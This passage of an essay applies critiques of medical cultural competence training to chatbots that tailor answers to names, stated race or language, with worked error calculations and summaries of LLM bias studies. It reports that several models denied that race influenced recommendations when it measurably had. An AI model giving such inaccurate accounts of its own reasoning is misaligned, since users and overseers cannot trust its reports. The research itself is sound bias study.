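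### Questions about the patient's own view of an illness

A clinician with humility still needs to know what to ask. Kleinman and Benson recommend the "explanatory models approach", a set of questions that Kleinman and others had introduced in the 1970s. The clinician asks "What do you call this problem?" and also asks what the patient thinks caused it, how serious it is, what it does inside the body, and what the patient fears most about the illness and the treatment. These questions are about the patient's own views, not the views of a group such as Mexicans, so the answers are individual cues in the terms used above for chatbots.

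These questions form part of a longer "mini-ethnography", a short version of the way anthropologists study how people live. It has six steps:

1. Ask about the patient's ethnic identity and whether it matters to them.
2. Find out what is at stake in the illness, such as relationships, money, religious commitments or life itself.
3. Use the questions above to learn what the illness means to the patient.
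4. Ask about stresses and sources of support, including work, money and family.
5. Consider how the clinician's own background and the culture of medicine affect the relationship.
6. Check whether attention to culture is helping this patient, and whether it is doing any harm.

The procedure has clinicians find out how important ethnicity is to each patient. Its fourth step would have revealed the working hours of the bus driver whose son had HIV. For clinicians with very little time, Kleinman and Benson reduce the procedure to asking what matters most to the patient in the illness and its treatment.

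They also warn that some clinicians misuse the approach by recording a patient's explanation as if it were a blood test result and using it to end the conversation. The patient's answer can then become as fixed as an entry on a trait list. A patient who says in March that she is afraid of surgery may have changed her mind by May, and her notes won't show it unless somebody asks again.

Trainers and students mentioned Kleinman's questions to Jenks more often than any other model. One medical school administrator, who was African American, had previously taught from a series of books on ethnic groups, and found that some of the book on African Americans "works, and some of it doesn't". She preferred the questions because they gave students a process that would work with any set of beliefs. *An anthropological approach to teach and evaluate cultural competence in medical students* (Hsieh, Hsu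 and Wang, 2016) describes a hospital in Taiwan where 91 students each wrote a mini-ethnography of a patient. A teaching hospital can evidently make this routine, but the researchers analysed the students' essays and did not study the effect on patients.

### The Cultural Formulation Interview

The most thoroughly studied method of this kind is the Cultural Formulation Interview (CFI), which the American Psychiatric Association included in DSM-5, the 2013 edition of its manual of mental disorders. The CFI's 16 questions cover the patient's view of the problem, its causes, sources of support, past attempts to get help, and hopes for treatment. According to *Cultural Formulation*, the clinician explains that a person's background can include languages, communities, family origins, gender and faith, then asks which aspects are most important to the patient. The clinician adapts the next questions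 to the answer, so the patient decides whether they discuss ethnicity.

An international field trial tested a 14-question pilot version of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview with 75 clinicians and 318 patients in six countries. *Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Svamo, DeMarinis and Haug, 2026) reports that both groups found the pilot version practical, acceptable and useful. These opinions don't show whether the interview improves care.

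In *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice from implementing the DSM-5 cultural formulation interview* (2022), Wallin, Galanti and colleagues report a randomised trial in Stockholm. It compared 134 new psychiatric patients who had the CFI as well as the usual assessment with 122 who had only the usual assessment. The table gives the percentage of patients with each result, with the CFI group first.

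| Result of the assessment | All patients | Native language not Swedish | Native Swedish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive disorder | 34 v 28 | 42 v 26 | 29 v 32 |
| Anxiety disorder | 28 v 29 | 23 v 28 | 33 v 28 |
| More than one diagnosis | 20 v 24 | 33 v 20 | 11 v 29 |
| No definite diagnosis yet | 27 v 24 | 32 v 24 | 20 v 19 |

The higher rate of depression among patients with another native language was not statistically significant, though it suggests that the CFI helped clinicians notice symptoms they would otherwise have missed. The only significant result of the 12 was the lower rate of multiple diagnoses among native Swedish speakers, which the researchers had not predicted. With 12 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce 0.6 significant results on average. Different clinicians assessed the two groups, which might explain some of the differences.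 The trial also could not show which diagnoses were correct.

Trials with families have had mixed results. Svamo and colleagues cite an American randomised trial by Sanchez and colleagues, in which Spanish-speaking families of children aged two to seven who had the CFI attended more, had better treatment results and felt better understood. Viksten Assel, Åhlén and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview in the child mental health assessment*, found no difference in families' working relationship with clinicians or in parents' confidence in the treatment. Children in the CFI group had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression, but the study was not randomised and stopped early, after recruiting only 57 of the 248 children it needed. None of these findings directly shows whether the interview reduces stereotyping.

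Getting clinicians to use the CFI has been difficult. Silvius, Antezana and Ghane (2024), in *Symptom vs context*, studied the largest provider of mental health services in the Netherlands, which in 2017 made the CFI part of every first assessment. Clinicians used it in 13.2 per cent of those assessments. Some said that the number of questions made them lose contact with the patient. Of the 150 clinicians who answered a survey, about 60 per cent thought the CFI was useful only with ethnic minority patients. Only a fifth of those invited replied, so the figure may not represent the whole staff. But clinicians who hold this view will use a patient's apparent ethnicity to decide whether to ask about culture, so they will again be making an assumption about the group before the interview begins.

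In *Culture hidden in plain sight*, Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar (2026) reviewed the experiences of 128 clinicians in nine countries. Patients told them about family duties, money and relationships, but many clinicians did not regard this as cultural information or know how to use it in treatment. Danish clinicians were embarrassed to ask about cultural identity, because "culture" in Denmark can stand in for race and the question might make patients feel like outsiders. Swedish clinicians were more comfortable asking, partly because they could ask every patient, immigrant or not.

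### Individual beliefs without social conditions

Jenks's more basic objection to open-mindedness is that trainers still described culture as a set of beliefs and habits, though they now attributed these to the individual instead of the group. They paid little attention to why people held those beliefs or what their circumstances had to do with it.

In one exercise, hospital staff circled the words that described them, such as Latino, lesbian, Catholic or lower class. This was a good way to show that everyone belongs to several groups. But it presented being lower class as an identity comparable to being Catholic, and participants did not discuss how belonging to any of these groups affected someone's income, treatment by others or access to a doctor.

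Jenks repeatedly heard that some Black patients with diabetes refused insulin because they believed it caused blindness and amputations. Clinicians had learned to ask about such beliefs, but they stopped asking once the patient agreed to take insulin. Jenks wanted them to also ask why these patients knew so many people with badly controlled diabetes. Perhaps the patients had seen relatives start insulin only when the disease was advanced, and then lose their sight or a leg. In that case the belief would be a mistaken conclusion from real experience, and correcting it would do nothing about the late treatment.

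Treating culture as personal choice can also make prejudice harder to challenge. In a class discussion of unequal access to health insurance, one medical student asked why people would worry about insurance when they were trying to have $300 wheel rims. An African American classmate told Jenks that the remark showed how little the training had achieved. But the remark was hard to challenge using what the course had taught, because a student could describe the supposed preference for rims as a personal choice shaped by culture. Hester (2012) likewise argues in *The promise and paradox of cultural competence* that the field will not remove health inequalities unless it deals with race and racism.

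The objection applies more to the classes Jenks attended than to the original proposals. Tervalon and Murray-García want doctors to address the causes of poor health in their communities, and they want medical schools to examine their own staffing and interpreter services. Kleinman and Benson's fourth step covers work and money, but the eight-question version popular with Jenks's trainers does not ask about either directly. A busy clinician who uses only those questions could easily fail to notice that a patient who understands the treatment cannot afford it.

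### Groups too small to get a session

A general approach can also make small groups less visible. The organiser of a health conference for medical students told Jenks that a Native American health association had complained about the programme. It had sessions on African American, Latino, and Asian and Pacific Islander health, but none on Native American health. The organisers replied that they could not have a speaker on every culture, and that they aimed to prepare students for patients of any background.

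On its own, that is a reasonable defence of teaching general skills, but the organisers applied it only to the group they had left out, while three larger groups kept their sessions. The association accepted the answer, though the organiser later wondered why they had not tried harder, given Los Angeles's large Native American population. Jenks points out that minorities often have to present themselves as a group to get institutions to notice their problems. If a clinic has no interpreter for a language or no service in a neighbourhood, even excellent interviews with individual patients may not reveal the gap, because the people affected may never come in.

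### Doctors who wait for culture to come up

For *Cultural competency training of GP Registrars* (2015), Watt, Abbott and Reath interviewed 14 family doctors in Western Sydney who supervised trainees. Nine relied on what each patient told them and did not think they needed much knowledge of the patient's culture. Several thought that acting on such knowledge would be stereotyping. One said that if a doctor gets "the individual stuff right, culture is encompassed in that".

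In practice, these doctors often explored culture only after something had gone wrong, such as when a patient ignored advice or kept returning with the same complaint. Watt and colleagues found that fear of stereotyping sometimes kept clinicians from asking about cultural differences. Some clinicians in the review by Deshmukh and colleagues similarly avoided questions about culture, family support, guilt or shame because they worried about seeming to stigmatise the patient.

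Waiting has a drawback that the doctor may never notice. Patients often leave a consultation without mentioning everything on their minds, and those who feel badly treated may go elsewhere, so the doctor sees mainly the patients who were content to stay. Psychiatric News (2022) reports a related warning from researchers on the CFI that putting off a conversation about differences in identity may deepen patients' mistrust by suggesting that the therapist doesn't care about their experiences.

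The other supervisors in Sydney used what they knew of a patient's background from the start. One expected some families to object to a doctor giving a relative bad news directly, and tried to negotiate with them instead of insisting on the rules. Another referred patients to dietitians who spoke their language. These doctors worried about stereotyping too, and one said workshops on Aboriginal patients had led him to expect people quite unlike those he met. The study was small, its volunteers were probably more interested in the subject than most doctors, and the researchers did not interview patients, so it cannot show which approach gave better care.

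Doctors who wait for patients to mention their background can miss it. Most of the supervisors thought it was up to patients to say that they were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. When accreditation rules required practices to ask, some doctors were surprised by how many of their patients were. One said that patients "just don't identify themselves unless you ask."

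## What the critique predicts for chatbots

The doctors in Western Sydney could decide whether to bring up a patient's culture. A chatbot that personalises its answers can change its advice because of a surname, before anyone mentions culture. How often the changed advice will be wrong depends on how much a person's group reveals about them, which researchers have measured for nationality.

### How much nationality reveals about a person's values

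Survey researchers separate the variation in values between countries from the variation within them. A chatbot given only a user's nationality can estimate the average values in that country, but not how the user's values differ from that average.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of survey data, the largest covering almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. They thought conformity was the only value that was a good candidate for measuring culture as a shared system of meaning. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, report the resulting estimate that country explains, on average, only 2 to 12 per cent of the variance in individuals' values.

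Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, found a higher figure. They combined 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's scheme of four values, which include individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Differences between the 32 countries or regions accounted for about 16 to 21 per cent of the variance in these values, and differences within them accounted for the rest. But their data were sample averages, which hide differences among the people in each sample, so country probably accounts for a smaller share of the variance among individuals. They cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's own survey that put this share at 1 to 7 per cent.

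Country may not be the most informative group. In the same data, seven broad occupational categories accounted for roughly half the variance in acceptance of unequal power. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. If a user writes "I am a Chinese lawyer", their job could be a better guide to some of their values than their nationality.

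Whether 10 or 15 per cent is a lot depends on the comparison. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* uses personality as a benchmark, because few people would say culture determines it. Among 144,857 workers in 31 language groups, language group explained 7 to 17 per cent of the variance in values and 3 to 12 per cent in personality, and the difference between the two was not significant. *Personality traits across countries* reports that country explains only 1.8 per cent of the variance in personality on average.

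Nationality can still be useful despite these figures. *Cultures and Persons* accepts that values vary far more between individuals than between nations, but argues that describing national differences can help predict how individuals vary. Differences between countries may also be growing. *Worldwide divergence of values* reports that countries have moved apart in their values, while disagreement has risen within some countries and fallen within others.

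Surveys of abstract values can also miss differences in how people act on those values. Hanel and colleagues asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value mattered. The typical examples differed by country, although students could usually match examples from elsewhere to the right value. Hanel and colleagues also cite research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less strongly. Taras and colleagues add that language, food and traditions may follow national borders more closely than values do. A chatbot that knows a user's country could therefore predict their food and traditions well but their sense of duty to family poorly.

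### What a group cue is worth

Suppose a chatbot treats certain surnames as a sign that the user belongs to a group, and that this is correct 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the group's members hold some belief, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else (all the figures in this example are invented). Of 100 users with such a surname, 80 belong to the group, and 48 of them hold the belief. Another 4 hold it among the 20 who do not belong. The probability that a user with the cue holds the belief is therefore:

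P(belief | cue) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

The chatbot will be wrong about 48 of the 100 users if it assumes the belief and 52 if it never does, so using the surname prevents only four errors. A perfectly reliable cue wouldn't solve the problem, because if all 100 users had stated their nationality, 60 would hold the belief and the chatbot would still be wrong about the other 40.

If anything, the example overstates how informative the cue is. With two groups of equal size and rates of 60 and 20 per cent, about 17 per cent of the variance lies between the groups. That is within the range that Taras and colleagues found and above the range that Hanel and colleagues give.

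The medical student who defended stereotypes to Jenks was thinking of a much stronger pattern, one that holds for 95 per cent of a group. If the figure is 95 per cent instead of 60, the belief is true of 76 members and 4 non-members, or 80 of the 100 users. The table compares assuming the belief, never assuming it, and asking the user, again supposing that 98 people in 100 give a clear answer.

| What the chatbot does | Errors per 100 users if 60% of the group hold the belief | Errors per 100 users if 95% do |
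|---|---|---|
| Assumes the belief | 48 | 20 |
| Never assumes it | 52 | 80 |
| Asks | 2 | 2 |

The student is right that a stereotype this accurate is much better than ignoring the group. But with two equal groups and rates of 95 and 20 per cent, the difference between the groups would account for about 58 per cent of the variance, far above the estimates for values. Differences this large are easier to find in things like which language people speak.

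Asking makes the fewest errors in both cases, but it takes the user's time. In the 60 per cent case, asking 100 questions prevents 46 errors compared with assuming the belief, so asking is worthwhile unless answering a question is nearly half as bad as getting the wrong advice. In the 95 per cent case, 100 questions prevent only 18 errors, so a question has to be less than about a fifth as bad as an error for asking to be worthwhile. A chatbot suggesting dinner can reasonably guess, because a bad suggestion is little worse for the user than a question. Guessing is much harder to defend when someone asks how to tell their father that he is dying.

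### Five predictions

The criticism of cultural competence training leads to five predictions about chatbots, and experiments or studies of real users could contradict any of them.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A group cue moves answers towards a prototype, a picture of the typical member | Answers to members of the group stay as varied as before, or move closer to each user's own views |
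| Members who differ from the prototype get the worst answers | The cue helps atypical members as much as typical ones |
| Warnings against stereotyping help little | A short instruction removes most of the cue's effect on the advice itself |
| The majority's culture passes as no culture | "I am American" changes answers about as much as "I am Nepali" |
| Removing group information brings back a generic default | Without the information, answers suit minority users as well as they suit the majority |

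Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, gives a technical reason to expect the move towards a prototype. The softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, amplifies the most likely outputs, so common expressions tend to displace rare ones. In the 60 per cent example, a chatbot that always gave the most likely answer would turn a belief held by 52 of the 100 users into advice for all of them. Choosing answers at random according to their probabilities would restore variety without improving accuracy. The chatbot would assume the belief for about 52 users, but often the wrong ones, and would make about 50 errors. Varied answers can still be wrong for the people who receive them, so researchers need to know what each user believes.

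If the chatbot switched from never assuming the belief to always assuming it, 52 users would get better advice and 48 would get worse advice. Of those 48, 32 belong to the group but do not share the belief, and the other 16 do not belong to the group. Average accuracy would rise by four percentage points, so a test that reported only the average would show a small improvement. To find the harm, researchers have to compare results for typical and atypical members of the group, with and without the cue.

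The prediction about warnings comes from Jenks's doubt that a caution under a list could undo the list's effect. Similarly, a chatbot instructed not to stereotype might only add "every family is different" to the same advice. But the precedent gives weaker support here, because a company can put the instruction into every conversation, while a nurse may forget a caution on a handout.

Small changes in the form of a request can affect how closely a model matches a culture. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer 72 survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. When it reasoned before choosing an answer, its average similarity to real respondents was higher for all four countries, rising from 0.60 to 0.68 for China. When the researchers asked for texts such as editorials and interviews, 29 to 40 per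 cent of the responses took no classifiable position. A warning that works on a multiple-choice questionnaire might therefore have a different effect in an ordinary conversation.

Taylor's description of medicine as a "culture of no culture" suggests that a chatbot's default answers may also seem neutral while reflecting a particular culture. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, review evidence that models fall back on Western norms when they judge moral dilemmas, interpret idioms or offer advice. If so, telling a model that the user is American should change its answers little, because the default already suits Americans.

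*Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a way to detect a default of this kind. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so a model that doesn't know the country should be uncertain about which side people drive on. The paper measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, which should fall to 0 once the model is told the country.

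Saha and colleagues put 25 questions about everyday customs to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with and without the name of a country. Naming the United States or India made the model less uncertain on 48 per cent of the questions, naming China or Kenya on 40 per cent, and naming Iran on 24 per cent. They take the model's low awareness of variation in areas such as food and colours as a sign of strong bias towards certain cultures. They present the test as an illustration, and a test of one small model and five countries cannot show how common the problem is.

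A model with no cue gives its default answer by definition, so to test the last prediction, researchers can check whether that answer suits some groups better than others. In the 60 per cent example, ignoring the surname produces 52 errors, all affecting people who hold the belief, so ignoring the group moves the errors to different people. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) argues that there is "no neutral default" and that identity returns through proxies when developers try to leave it out. For instance, a company that removes users' names still leaves their dialect in the conversation.

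### Where a chatbot differs from a handout

The precedent concerns what people do with information about groups, so parts of it may not apply to chatbots. Fuller traced stereotyping in medicine to the way doctors learn to diagnose, and a language model has had no such training. But a model can give essentialist advice without believing anything about a group's inner nature, because the associations in its training text are enough. The predictions are therefore about a chatbot's answers, and they could be right even if Fuller's explanation doesn't apply to models.

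A chatbot can also make finer distinctions than a handout. The packet Jenks described had one list for all "Asians", while a model can draw on information about region, religion, age, occupation and migration. This could reduce errors, especially if occupation is as informative as Taras and colleagues found. But these are still distinctions between groups, and a Nepali engineer in her thirties may differ from most other Nepali engineers her age.

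A chatbot's ability to ask questions could matter more. The length of the Cultural Formulation Interview discouraged some Dutch clinicians, but a chatbot could ask every user a short question. It could also give a conditional answer, such as one plan if the user's mother wants to move in and another if she would rather keep her own home. Saha and colleagues want systems to state what information they lack about a user's culture and ask as few questions as possible to get it. But the researchers observe that chatbots seldom detect their own limitations and act on them.

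Any remaining error is more serious in a chatbot because it has so many users. Nurses who have read different handouts will make different mistakes, and a patient unhappy with one nurse may see another on the next shift, but a widely used model can repeat the same mistake with everyone who shares a cue. At the error rate in the 60 per cent example, a model that assumed a million users held the belief would be wrong in 480,000 cases.

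Users will also have trouble noticing these mistakes because, as Yan and colleagues pointed out, the chatbot doesn't tell them it is adapting. A patient who receives no pain relief knows that she is in pain, but a user who sees only one answer has no reason to suspect a mistake. Critics could point to the printed trait lists, as they did with Pearson's table. A model has no written list to inspect, so researchers have to reconstruct the pattern by sending the same question many times with different names.

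That kind of experiment is nevertheless much easier to run with a chatbot than with a nurse. Jenks could not present one nurse with a thousand patients who differed only in surname, but researchers can do almost exactly that with a model. They can also repeat the test after a company has tried to correct the problem. Health care had little evidence of this kind, which may be the best reason to turn the old criticism into predictions.

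### Essentialism and the costs of ignoring identity

Some AI researchers have adopted the anthropologists' criticism directly. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines the assumptions about culture in 20 well-known benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Many of the benchmarks treat culture as a body of facts about a country's food, holidays and practices, which AlKhamissi and colleagues liken to early trait lists in anthropology.

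AlKhamissi and colleagues identify six recurring flaws in benchmarks, two of which closely match the complaints about hospital handouts. The first is treating a nation as a culture. SeaExam, for example, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. The second is assuming that members of a culture agree. Several benchmarks take the majority's judgement as the correct answer and treat disagreement as noise, so a model gets no credit for recognising that many people in a country think otherwise. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may be rewarding the behaviour that critics of trait lists objected to. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not test this, and they chose the benchmarks by hand. They would still keep nationality as one layer among many.

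Mwesigwa argues that researchers should start with "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?", because a narrow definition fixed in a data set risks essentialising the people it describes. Kleinman and Benson's interview starts in a similar way, with the clinician asking whether ethnicity matters to the patient before asking anything else about it. For a chatbot, the question would be whether a user's background has any bearing on the request, which can't be determined from a surname.

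Other researchers worry more that models adapt too little to culture. Plum and colleagues define cultural reasoning as the ability to recognise culture-specific knowledge, values and norms and to adjust an answer to what the individual user expects. They consider some bias desirable, meaning that a model should adopt a culturally situated point of view when the situation calls for it. They also cite a finding that models may have information about how values differ between countries but fail to adjust their advice. More adaptation would correct that failure, but adapting to the country's average instead of the user's own expectations would produce the stereotyping that the critics predict.

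Dunivin and colleagues argue that ignoring identity can itself do harm, for example when a chatbot helps to interpret a child's behaviour. Gender affects how children express distress and how readily adults suspect autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so a chatbot that ignores it could continue a long history of missed diagnoses. When they interviewed chatbots, the first answers from versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 opposed considering identity and favoured treating each person as "a unique individual". Dunivin and colleagues think developers have an incentive to encourage such answers, because a mistaken remark about someone's identity is an obvious failure, while the harms of ignoring identity are spread out and hard to see.

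The diagnosis example is persuasive because knowledge about a group can suggest a possibility that someone might otherwise miss, as it could have done in Miss Lin's case. That knowledge is a reason to look more closely at the child, and the diagnosis still depends on the child's own behaviour. Another of their examples offers less support for personalisation. It is a business email in which the right degree of directness depends on whether the setting is Japanese, Iranian or Italian. The relevant culture is that of the situation the user is asking about, so the chatbot doesn't have to assign a culture to the user.

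Saha and colleagues defend culture as a good starting estimate when a system has no other information about a user's preferences, and one the system can replace as it gathers more. The worked example shows how much the accuracy of this estimate depends on the subject. For a custom that nearly everyone in a country follows, it will be right most of the time. For a value that varies as much as those in the surveys, it may be only slightly more accurate than an estimate that ignores the user's background, and the two will be wrong about different people.

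Despite their different starting points, both sides want models to acknowledge variation and uncertainty. Dunivin and colleagues recommend that a model show which parts of an identity it is treating as relevant, ask for missing information and invite correction, for example with "if this doesn't fit your situation, tell me". On its own, that sentence could be as ineffective as the warning on a hospital handout, because users can't correct assumptions the model hasn't stated. A sentence such as "I have assumed that your mother expects to live with you" gives the user something specific to reject.

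## Chatbots that infer identity from a name, a statement or a language

Most experiments that change only the group cue in a question used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer versions have since replaced those models, so the figures may not hold for current chatbots.

### Names

Pawar and colleagues took 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries, half men's and half women's. They added "My name is" and one of the names to the instructions that open a conversation, then asked about food, clothing or traditions. They tested four models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 32B, Mistral Nemo and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The four models gave about 360,000 answers in total. They also ran a smaller test on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

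The researchers used another model, Llama 3.1 70B, to classify whether each answer leaned towards a particular country, based mainly on the answer's first suggestion. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 91 per cent of a sample of 300 answers. Some answers leaned towards a country even when the prompt contained no name, so the researchers subtracted the rate without a name from the rate with one.

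Korean, Japanese, Indian and Russian names had some of the strongest effects, while Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had weak ones. With a name in the prompt, the average share of clothing answers that leaned towards the name's country rose from 0.1 to 5 per cent. For traditions, the share rose from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent, so about nine in ten of those answers still didn't lean towards the name's country.

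The wording of the questions explains some of the effect. The word "tradition" increased it more than any other word, and someone who asks which traditional outfit to wear to a wedding may well want to follow their own family's traditions. But the list also included questions with no sign that the user wanted a cultural answer, such as which foods boost energy levels.

These results give mixed support to the prediction that the majority's culture is not recognised as a culture. When no name was given, answers leaned disproportionately towards the United States, but also towards Türkiye, China and Italy. Adding American names had one of the stronger effects, although the prediction implies that it should change the answers little.

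A model can choose the wrong country when a name is common in several. For a user called Mark, about 10 per cent of answers leaned towards the United States and 1 per cent towards Canada, though the name is popular in both. The researchers also asked models to guess where names came from. For 92.5 per cent of the Canadian names, a model listed Canada as a possibility but chose another country when it could give only one. The United States has more than eight times Canada's population, so "American" is a sensible guess for a name that is equally common in both, but it is wrong for every Canadian with that name.

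### Stated and implied race

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (*Stereotype or Personalization?*, 2024) compared users who stated their race with users who only implied it. They sent about 120,000 requests for advice on universities or neighbourhoods to seven models: GPT-4o mini and a larger GPT-4 model, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The imaginary users were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian Americans. Some stated their race, for instance by writing "keep in mind, I am Black". Others wrote in a dialect or mentioned something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

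For each recommended place, the researchers looked up the share of students or residents who belonged to the user's group. Stating a race raised this share most, except for White users. Mentioning something associated with a group had a smaller but consistent effect, while dialect usually had little or none.

A higher share doesn't necessarily mean a better recommendation. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" may want a university with many Black students, and a model that ignored the remark would serve her badly. The effect of an implied cue is harder to defend, because the volunteer may not be Black and hasn't asked the model to consider race.

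The researchers then had the user ask, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The models usually answered yes when non-White users had stated their race, but at most 7.7 per cent of the time when users had only implied it. For the neighbourhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended, the table gives the average percentage of residents who shared the user's race.

| User | Model said race played a part | Model said it did not | No cue in the prompt |
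|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50.0 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Black | 36.5 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Hispanic | 47.2 | 38.7 | 32.6 |
| Asian | 17.5 | 12.9 | 9.9 |

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet told Black users that race had played no part in its recommendations, it had still recommended neighbourhoods with more Black residents than it did without a cue. Most of the other models showed similar gaps, though not in every case. GPT-4o mini's university recommendations for Black users averaged 11.18 per cent Black students when it denied using race and 11.17 per cent without a cue. A false denial may not be an attempt to hide anything, because a model has no record of what it would have recommended to someone else. But such denials make asking the chatbot a poor way for users to find out whether it has stereotyped them.

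White users received much the same recommendations with or without a cue. This supports the prediction about the majority's culture more clearly than the results for names do. It also supports the prediction that removing group information brings back a generic default.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots also shift their answers towards a prototype of the user's group. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8 per cent of the Black residents of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. The figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro was over 50 per cent. But Llama also gave White users a narrow range of neighbourhoods, so part of the problem was a general lack of variety.

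When users stated their race, the models also explained their university recommendations differently, stressing science and technology for Asian students and agricultural programmes for Black students. Several historically Black universities began as agricultural colleges, so the emphasis on agriculture may partly reflect which universities the models had chosen, but it would still not help a student who wanted to study law.

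### Interests that contradict a stated identity

A user's interests can also act as a group cue. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) generated 14,000 conversations from templates for three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). The user either stated an age, gender, race or social class at the start or gave no such information, then asked for advice in six further messages. These mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of a group. Miso soup, for instance, counted as stereotypically Asian.

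The researchers examined the models' answers and trained a probe, a simple classifier that matches a model's internal numbers to a group. When the user hadn't stated a race, the probe for Gemma picked "Asian" in 98.8 per cent of conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, compared with 7.4 per cent of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero.

When the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2 per cent of their answers. Their assumptions about the user's identity were more apparent in answers to indirect questions. For example, after one conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", with Korean street food and K-pop.

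In other conversations, the user's interests clashed with their stated identity. A White user might talk about stereotypically Asian food and hobbies, for example. For White users, and for anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe picked the group that matched their interests in 56 to 74 per cent of conversations and the stated group in only 24 to 39 per cent. Llama's probe was more accurate on race but picked the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations.

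The answers themselves changed less. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. The probe may exaggerate what the models had inferred. The researchers trained it on short introductions, and in neutral conversations it came to classify many users of Gemma and Llama as children. Still, a second measure, based on how likely the model was to name each group, also showed that stereotypes influenced the models.

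As with the nurse who dismissed a Latina patient's moaning, an association with a group outweighed direct evidence from the person.

Neplenbroek and colleagues corrected much of the problem by adjusting the model's internal numbers towards the group the user had stated. When the user had not stated a group, the researchers adjusted the numbers towards "no information" instead. This did not stop the model from guessing, and its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

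### Earlier conversations and questions of fact

In these experiments the researchers wrote the users' messages themselves. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) at Oxford instead used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various language models in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They placed each conversation before new questions about salaries, medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits or politically charged facts, and gave the combined text to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The correct answer to each question did not depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions.

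In some of the five areas, the answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. Place of birth and residence made a difference about as often. These figures don't measure how much the answers changed. Both models suggested lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications, but the largest average gap was just over $400.

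The differences did not always favour White users. Both models were more likely to tell members of most non-White groups than White users to see a doctor about the same symptoms. On legal questions, Qwen3 gave favourable answers to Black users more often than to White users, while Llama 3 showed no consistent difference between ethnic groups. On politically charged facts, both models gave more liberal answers to Hispanic users than to White users, and more conservative answers to Black users.

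Kearney and colleagues deliberately chose medical and legal questions on which the models were uncertain, which probably made changes more common than they would be in ordinary use. They also could not tell which part of a conversation caused a change, because people differ in what they discuss as well as how they write, and some may have stated their identity. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so a difference that looks racial might reflect where they came from. The study therefore shows that earlier conversations can affect answers to factual questions, but it does not show that the cause is a person's way of writing, which the title suggests.

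### The language of the prompt

The language a user writes in can affect a model's answer even when the model has information about the user's nationality. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives the example of a British user who asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. The study tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on 391 multiple-choice items about everyday life, based on 79 questions. Each item appeared in English, Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Korean, Greek and Persian.

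They measured agreement between languages with a version of Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed rate at which a model gives the same answer in two languages, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If the answers matched 60 per cent of the time and chance would produce 40 per cent, κ would be 0.33. Complete agreement normally gives a value of 1. The actual scores were 0.31 for Qwen, 0.41 for Llama and 0.58 for Gemma.

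Specifying a nationality raised these scores only slightly, to averages of 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62. Only 42 to 58 per cent of the answers matched the specified country. But the instruction took the form "You are a person from Mexico", so it assigned the nationality to the model rather than to the user. A user's statement of their own nationality might have a different effect.

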